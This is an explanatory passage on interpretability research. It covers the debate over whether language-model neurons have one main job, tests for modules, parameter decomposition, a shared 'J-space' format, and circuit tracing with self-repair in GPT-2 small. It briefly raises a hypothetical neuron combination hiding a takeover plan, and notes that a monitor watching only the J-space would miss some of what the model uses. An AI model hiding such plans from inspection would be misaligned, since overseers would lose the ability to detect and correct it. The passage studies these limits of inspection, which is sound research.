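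One way to guard against this is to check whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new inputs, as the V shape did. Another is to examine copies of the network saved during training to see whether the meanings developed from one another. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons develop this way and has found the pattern everywhere he has looked.

Cammarata also thinks researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of description. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he says he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run. On this view, a neuron often acts as a gate for a region of the network, and researchers should ask what it lets through and keeps out.

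### Counting neurons with one job

Most of the public argument has been about language models, particularly Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. The estimate comes from a preliminary audit, in which another 7 percent or so had two related jobs and about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

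A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. The neurons in the earlier examples could not go below zero, but those in many current language models can, because they multiply two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the neuron's input vector, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that stays close to zero when its input is negative. The first factor acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign of the activation. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Each neuron therefore has two poles, positive and negative, which may have different functions.

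Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs might be unrelated.

What counts as one main job is partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata says the share of neurons with one main job changes with the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer, the density of the smaller circuits that feed the neuron, and the observer's view of what "one thing" is. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. One could call this one job with offshoots or several jobs. When counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not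 arbitrary mixtures.

Tools can also make a neuron appear to have unrelated uses when it doesn't. In many of the cases where the Titanic neuron seemed to be doing something unrelated, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it only looked at the words that came before. Cammarata regards the percentages as a rough indication and had removed them from an earlier draft, but his reviewers wanted some number.

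Many people compared the 90 percent with a much lower figure from 2023, which came from an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. The project used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Only 5,203 of the explanations, the 1.7 percent in the table below, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations.

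| Count | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A short explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of poles |

The first and third counts differ in model, unit and test, so the increase from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure progress on any single question. Mowshowitz makes the same point, though he calls the essay a solid contribution. The middle row, which the Hindustan Times reports, is more useful because it concerns the same network as the first. The neurons didn't change, so the increase from 1.7 to about 70 percent must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error isn't the main uncertainty.

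*NeuronScope* (2026) divides meanings more strictly. It breaks down each neuron's behaviour into single conditions that can each be proved wrong, then groups similar conditions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a version of this method found about five groups per neuron. One group might concern words that express a cause, and another the use of prepositions. Cammarata could accept five groups and still say that the neuron has one main job, if the groups are related. The difference between one and five supports at least his claim that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

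### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies in effect that little depends on the exact definition. He cares more about why things share a neuron, since related meanings can be studied without untangling the network first. This is a reasonable answer about method, but the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job depends on the definition.

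Nanda also objects that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labels for the two neurons would not reveal this. Cammarata expects understanding to build up as it does in a crossword, where each answer narrows down the neighbouring ones, so explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the most important parts. A full explanation might expose an odd combination of neurons, but nobody has yet explained a whole language model this way.

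Jacob Hilton of ARC has written that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because labeling a neuron does not explain what the network does with it. ARC described five neurons of its 432-parameter network fairly well but still could not derive the network's accuracy. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it does not make the underlying problems easier.

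A post that Mowshowitz quotes lists Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders, among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine. According to IBTimes UK, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, answered with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz interprets him as slightly less pessimistic than before. The point that would matter most to Yudkowsky is the idea that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which Cammarata calls "highly speculative" in the essay.

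### Prediction as a test

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. They avoid the argument about what counts as one concept by asking what a neuron does in its circuits. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then group its uses into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

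They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model given a neuron's description was 95 percent accurate at telling random text from passages that make the neuron fire. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom contains anything close to a neuron's subject. A description that mentioned Colorado but left out the tornadoes would still pass.

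The second test is closer to the replacement standard. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired, but only where the neuron fires strongly. In the third test, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Together, the last two tests are strong evidence against the complaint that the descriptions are just made up afterwards.

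Tigges and colleagues also found that weak activations matter little on average. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on a picture of countless weak interactions, and this result is evidence against it. However, loss is an average over ordinary text, so a 2.9 percent rise could include large changes in a few unusual cases.

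The remaining 7.8 percent still amounts to 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks of each layer, and the researchers left another block, which is always on, untouched. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron in a large model had a clear description, a person trying to explain a single prediction would have more neurons to follow.

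In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes them fire. The negative pole of one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

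That result counts against arbitrary packing, at least on the output side. A neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector, whatever made it fire, so a vector that mixed unrelated concepts would keep adding the wrong one along with the right one. But a low rate of mixing doesn't make single neurons sufficient. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. (Other researchers have traced whole circuits of neurons in Llama.)

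### Curves instead of directions

Both sides of this dispute assume that a feature is a neuron or a straight direction. A third proposal, also from Goodfire, is that many of the natural units are manifolds, which are smooth curves and surfaces in the space of activations. *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives the months of the year as an example. Language models arrange them in a loop, with December next to January and far from June, probably because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts in the training text.

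Goodfire demonstrates the practical difference with a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for different car positions form a curve, with nearby positions next to each other, so no single direction represents the car's position even though it is a single number. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the line left the curve and the image became garbled. Sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented there.

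A curve can also look like a collection of unrelated features. In a language model, Goodfire found a curved surface that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder broke this surface into 23 features with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", Norwegian terms, legal party names and human evolutionary history. Most of these labels describe one place on the surface, and none is about rhyme. Here the method creates the apparent disorder, as Cammarata claims it does for the cat-and-car neuron, but the solution is to study a larger unit than the neuron. However, Goodfire chose this example, and it doesn't show how much of a language model consists of such surfaces.

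The two proposals from Goodfire may apply to different parts of a network. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects no single tool to win, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He would look for small subspaces in the residual stream, where the feature for a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. He considers the blocks of neurons fairly sparse and tractable already, and would use yet another method for attention. (Subspaces can also serve as modules.)

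The modular addition network shows how clean neurons and curved features can coexist. Most of its neurons follow simple formulas, but someone could describe each one correctly and still not notice that the network adds numbers by rotation.

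## Attempts to split trained networks into modules

A large model has too many neurons to study one at a time, so larger modules would be more useful. The neurons in the modular addition network formed similar groups, one for each frequency. Researchers have looked for modules in other trained networks by dividing up the neurons, the activation space or the weights, and what they find often depends on which of these they divide.

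### Double dissociation

To test whether two abilities rely on separate parts of the brain, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs task A but not task B, and damage to a second region impairs B but not A. The two results together are much stronger evidence than the first alone, which could just mean that A is harder and so any damage affects it first.

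Saha and colleagues apply this standard to artificial networks with three tests. In the strictest, two functions must use separate neurons. The second allows the activation space to be rotated first. The third allows any invertible linear map, with a limit on how much more it may stretch one direction than another.

A network with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose that one task needs a quantity a, another task needs a quantity b, and the network stores them like this:

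neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But the sum of the two neurons depends only on a, and their difference depends only on b. The sum and difference lie along perpendicular directions, so rotating the space by 45 degrees gives each task its own axis, and removing one axis leaves the other task intact.

If neuron 1 still holds a + b but neuron 2 holds b alone, the directions for a and b are only 45 degrees apart. No rotation can change that angle, but other linear maps can, such as one that subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to get a.

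Saha and colleagues score each separation by removing one subspace at a time and measuring how far the accuracy falls:

score = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

Negative results count as zero. They calculated this, for example, for networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue that determines which of the two to report. The average accuracies over ten such networks were:

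| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the average unintended drops are 0.036 and 0.026, which gives a score of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. That is high for this task. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37.

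### Modules that single neurons don't reveal

The main experiment used 256-unit recurrent networks, each trained on eleven tasks. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. One version used softplus units, which behave like a smooth ReLU, and the other used tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1.

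| What the test allows | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons only | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| A rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| A bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 percent of the units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30 percent in the tanh network. The ablations show that the tanh network still has separable parts, but they don't line up with its neurons. An earlier study was therefore premature in concluding from a similar difference in specialisation that tanh networks lack modular structure.

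A flexible enough map might produce a separation that has little to do with the network. Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks. In this comparison, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The separation therefore depends on how the networks organise the two tasks.

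The method also failed, as it should have, when one task was a version of the other with a delay or a distracting second input. The best linear setting then scored about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost zero in tanh networks. This result is reassuring about the method but also shows how narrow the test is. A programmer would write one routine for comparing two stimuli and call it from both tasks. A network might have such a routine too, but a search for two parts that each serve only one task can't find it. In the motion and colour networks, removing everything outside the two subspaces cut accuracy on each task by about 15 percentage points, so those networks do have some shared machinery outside the subspaces.

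### Evidence from retrieval

Saha and colleagues ran ablation experiments only on the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models they used retrieval, which tests what information a subspace contains. Yet they write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, also dissociate under ablation.

The vision test used 100 scenes, each in 100 artistic styles. The researchers found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the supposed style subspace and in the supposed content subspace. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When the researchers could only sort neurons into groups, both ratios were close to 1, which means no separation. The ResNets, an older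 family of image networks, showed little separation even with a linear map.

The language results look similar. In GPT-2 XL, sorting neurons into groups did not separate syntax from semantics. After a linear map, searching with the semantic subspace found sentences with matching grammar only about 5 percent as often as searching with the syntactic subspace did. Semantics separated less clearly, and paraphrases are also easier to match because they often share words.

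These results show that the information is separable, but not that the model uses each subspace for one function. In another experiment, on the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that explained about 77 percent of the variance in the strength of the motion and colour evidence, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A style subspace could be just as informative and have just as little effect on accuracy. Saha and colleagues say the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

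### A contract for splitting a classifier

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, by Lee and colleagues, judges a split by what happens to borderline inputs. Good average performance can hide errors on these inputs. The method takes a network that sorts inputs into classes and makes one copy of it for each class. A training process chooses which half of the neurons or channels to remove from each copy, and the rest keep their original weights. Each copy then scores its own class, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction.

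The result counts as a valid decomposition if it meets three conditions:

- It disagrees with the original network on at most 10 percent of borderline inputs, which are the fifth of the inputs where the original's top two logits are closest.
- No two copies overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units that both use divided by the number that at least one uses.
- Every copy is at least 30 percent smaller than the original.

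The overlap condition rules out the trivial solution of keeping almost the same subnetwork for every class, which doesn't divide the network. One standard pruning method did this. Its copies disagreed with the original on only 1 percent of borderline inputs, but they had an overlap of 0.994.

Of the four combinations of network and task, only a small version of BERT sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes met the whole contract. Its disagreement was 5.2 percent and its largest overlap was 0.36. The same kind of network failed when sorting news articles into four classes, with a disagreement of 21 percent. A ResNet and a vision transformer, both sorting small photographs into ten classes, also failed. Their copies could reproduce the original's borderline decisions only when the copies shared almost all their units.

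Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve borderline behaviour, and that vision models resist decomposition because they spread information about each class over many shared features. One success and three failures are limited evidence for such broad conclusions, particularly as one of the failures was a language model. To explain that failure, the researchers suggest that with only four classes, each boundary has to cover more of the subject matter, but they acknowledge that the two text tasks differ in other ways.

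Even the successful case is a weak form of modularity. If two copies each keep a random half of the units, they share a quarter of all the units and together use three quarters, an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap Lee and colleagues found was 0.36, so the copies were hardly more separate than random halves. The limit of 0.5 would let two copies share two thirds of their units. Individual copies are also unreliable. The worst disagreed with the original on about half of the borderline inputs, and only the combination of all 14 made up for its errors.

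The failures are also limited evidence against modules in vision models, because Lee and colleagues remove whole neurons or channels, which corresponds to the strictest of Saha and colleagues' three tests. The tanh network, whose modules appeared only after a rotation, would have failed that test too. Nobody has yet tried the same contract with subspaces instead of neurons.

### Splitting the weights

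Both of these approaches divide up a network's units or activations. Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead, and looks for pieces of the weights that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. A table of four weights is enough to show how this can work:

| 3 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |

A 2×2 table of weights with 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere is the sum of two simpler tables, although none of its weights is zero and so every weight seems to take part whatever the input is. The first simpler table has 2 in every position, and the second has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The input (1, 1) gives (4, 4) from the first and (0, 0) from the second, while (1, −1) gives (0, 0) from the first and (2, −2) from the second. Anyone explaining what the network does with either input can ignore the table that gives (0, 0).

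Each piece in this example has rank one, meaning it reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition also split a table into rank-one pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that these methods work on one layer at a time and can't identify mechanisms in superposition, because they never produce more pieces than the table has rows or columns. The paper proposed a method without these limits, but each of its pieces was as large as the entire network, so a hundred pieces needed a hundred times the memory. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that needs less memory.

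The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), is the first to cover a full language model. It looks for rank-one pieces that add up to the original weights, with any small remainder kept separately. Each piece should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary on any given input. Removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces should not change the output.

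The last requirement is the most demanding. Suppose one piece raises the logit for "cat" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes everything unnecessary at once could classify both as unnecessary, even though removing only one would change the output. The method therefore trains a second network to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. The output should stay almost the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between its g and 1. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests some at random and also searches for the ones that change the output most.

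Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or 2.1 percent, for each token. Most pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text. One pair in the attention layers detects "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Pieces in these layers usually span several heads, so the head is often not the unit of function, even though it is an obvious unit of the architecture.

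Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit the model by hand, rewriting the part that predicts emotions. They describe this as a proof of concept. It is good evidence by the standard of steering, but the model does noticeably worse when the pieces have to replace the full weights:

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
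| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss. Using only the necessary pieces therefore undoes most of the benefit of training, although the loss rises by less than a tenth. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the equivalent figure was 10 percent when other researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. Such different models are hard to compare, but parameter decomposition seems competitive.

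Parameter decomposition's advantage over other methods is less certain. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a model's blocks of neurons. With each method's usual training objective, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. When the objectives matched, it no longer did better in every case, though it adapted better to tests it hadn't trained on.

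The worst combinations of removals are a bigger problem. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original ones, with zero meaning no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps. A model that gave every token the same probability would differ from the original by about 11 at most, so the damage found after 160 steps made the predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

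This result gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who expect countless weak interactions to matter. Weakening thousands of the pieces that the method classifies as unnecessary can still destroy the model's behaviour if the proportions are chosen to do harm. However, ordinary text doesn't select such proportions, and random weakening did far less harm. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to searches for harmful proportions wouldn't be desirable. It is still unclear how much robustness a good explanation needs.

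The pieces also aren't modules yet. Some seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input points along the piece's reading direction or against it, much like the two poles of a neuron. Each piece also belongs to a single table of weights, while a mechanism may run through several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because they could understand most pieces without it. Grouping matters more for someone trying to follow a whole prediction, because the 205 pieces needed for one token form 20,910 pairs, and a near-decomposable arrangement would let that person ignore most of those pairs.

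Finally, the method assumes some modularity, in that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a network without this property couldn't be decomposed at all. The low average of 205 supports the assumption for this model, at least to the extent that the pieces reproduce its behaviour.

### The argument for internal interfaces

Anyone who finds modules also needs to know what passes between them. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay from around early 2023, Thane Ruthenis argues that the interfaces between modules may be the easiest and most valuable part of a network to understand.

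Ruthenis compares two collections of unknown programs. The first consists of machine code altered at random until each program worked. Reverse-engineering one of these programs hardly helps with the next, because each has its own structure. The programs in the second collection are all written in the same unfamiliar programming language. Working out that language may be as hard as reverse-engineering one of the random programs, but afterwards every program in the second collection is readable. Ruthenis expects a network's modules to resemble the first collection and the signals between them to resemble the second.

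The reasoning starts with a customer ordering a sculpture from an artist who can make many different ones. The customer's message has to identify one sculpture. If there are only a few, the two can number them, as long as each number always means the same sculpture. If there are too many to number, the message has to describe the sculpture by its parts, such as how many people it shows and each person's expression. The artist can interpret such messages only if they follow a consistent format. Two specialised modules in a network have the same problem, so training should give them a consistent format too. Anyone who worked out this format could read everything the modules exchange and change it with few side effects.

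The step from modules to a consistent format is fairly convincing, because a network's weights stay fixed after training, so a component can't change how it reads a signal. But this gives only one format per connection. Ruthenis expects some modules to each read the network's model of the world in a different way, which would leave many formats to decode. One commenter on the essay suggests there may be fewer, because if two modules already exchange signals in one format, a third that needs to reach either of them can probably learn that format more easily than establish a new one.

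Another commenter raised a stronger objection, questioning the assumption that there are modules in the first place. The commenter had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, a part of the MySQL database, and doubted that working software needs clear module boundaries. One InnoDB function has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Almost every database query uses it, and programmers have been optimising it for 20 years. The commenter argued that people under such pressure to optimise reuse whatever variable is available, and that a neural network will likewise reuse any neuron that carries useful information.

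A third commenter replied that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole program, and that comments in the code divide even this function into five phases. Each condition in it depends on only a few of the available variables. These points support the existence of modules in Simon's loose sense well, but they support Ruthenis's argument less well, because it requires boundaries clear enough for a format to develop at them. A transformer's shared residual stream doesn't enforce such boundaries.

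### A shared format without clear modules

Something like Ruthenis's shared format seems to exist in large language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, takes the term "global workspace" from a theory about the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work in isolation, and a shared workspace makes a small amount of information available to all of them. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that comes to mind but has no access to the circuits that adjust posture.

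Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the token's logit at that position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context and leaves a direction that generally makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. They call the combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

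The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations, but it disproportionately affects what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The directions for "Soccer" were active just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced them with the directions for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

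They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts of two concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the outside parts, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent. That rate fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

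The researchers selected these directions for their effect on the model's words, so an effect on its answers is to be expected. Two other findings are more relevant to Ruthenis's argument. The J-space directions connect with more of the model's weights than other directions do, both in the layers that write to the residual stream and in those that read from it, as expected of a format that many components share. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

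However, Gurnee and colleagues say they found no obviously separable input processors like those in the theory about the brain. They found a shared format, but not the modules that Ruthenis expected on either side of it. The format also applies only in the middle layers, and their method misses many concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

Components can affect each other without using the J-space, so it is not an interface in the strict engineering sense either. In another experiment, the model was given a passage about past events. When the task was to say when the events took place, the word "past" appeared in the J-space. When the task was only to predict the next word, "past" never appeared, but the model still produced a word in the right tense. Someone who monitored only the J-space would miss the tense information the model used to produce that word.

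## Tracing circuits in language models

Nobody has yet divided a whole language model into clear modules, but researchers can look for the circuit that produces a single behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They believed their explanation was the largest of its kind at the time. In one of their tests, they also found a form of entanglement that complicates most experiments on circuits.

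### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence, they subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right name. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

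A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out much the same procedure. They sorted these heads into seven groups:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
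| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using the mark from the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Take over if someone ablates the name movers |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced in the second. They let this change reach only one destination, such as the final logits or the name movers. If the logit difference fell sharply, that destination depended on the head.

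Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do. On average, the three name movers give "Mary" 59 percent of their attention. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The four S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name (the S stands for "subject") and the position where it first appeared. The position matters more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the positions differed, the effect was at least 88 percent as large as that of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. With outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, it was less than 8 percent as large. The heads therefore exchange something like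 a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of a value instead of the value. As with an interface, someone can describe the signal here without knowing how the earlier heads compute it.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues then ablated every head outside the circuit, setting each to its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves information about grammar but removes which name occurs twice. The remaining circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit includes every head that matters.

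Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, both should get worse by the same amount. This held when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when a search program chose heads to make the results differ, it found sets for which the circuit's and the model's logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. Bushnaq and colleagues later had the same problem with pieces of weights, where random removals did little harm but deliberately chosen ones were disastrous.

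The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence repeated John's name instead.

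This is a prediction about behaviour outside the original templates, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also don't fully understand why the examples work, because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which they never did in the sentences studied earlier.

The circuit also leaves out the neurons. Removing any single block of neurons except the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the later blocks together made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left all the neurons working in their other experiments and did not explain what the neurons contribute.

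### Self-repair

The most surprising result came from removing all three name movers at once. They seemed to produce the answer, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over their function. Wang and colleagues identified the eight most important of these backup name movers and examined what they do in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers. The other four variously attend to both names equally, attend mostly to "John", or seem to track the subjects of clauses.

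Researchers call this compensation self-repair. It is the second kind of entanglement, in which parts change what they do when someone alters another part. In a machine with clean interfaces, removing a module shows what it contributed because the other modules work as before. Removing the adder from the 6502, for example, wouldn't make the registers start adding. Engineers sometimes build in backups, such as a second power supply in a server, but they know which part is the backup and what switches it on. In GPT-2 small, researchers discovered the backup heads only after removing the name movers.

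The ablation changes the residual stream that a backup head reads but not the head's weights, so the head still computes the same function. A full description of the head would therefore remain correct, but the short descriptions that people can use, such as "tracks the subjects of clauses", no longer hold.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text in several families of models. They first calculated a head's direct effect, meaning how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far that logit fell. They defined

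self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model offsets 60 percent of the loss. Ablation alone would make the head look less than half as important as it is.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It is usually incomplete, and its size varies greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model compensates so much that it does better without the head. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by adding back a fixed percentage.

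### Where the compensation comes from

Wang and colleagues suspected that models compensate for ablated components because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units so that the network learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated even in models trained without dropout.

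Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair, possibly 30 percent, to a step that most studies treat as a technicality. Before the final multiplication, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left:

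change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The logit falls by less than half of the expected 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in the last layer of some models, where no later heads or neurons could have compensated. Setting a head's output to zero there sometimes raised the logit of the correct token.

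Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components have written. Removing a component leaves these neurons with less to cancel. Only a few neurons do this for any one prompt, but they differ between prompts, which makes the effect hard to predict.

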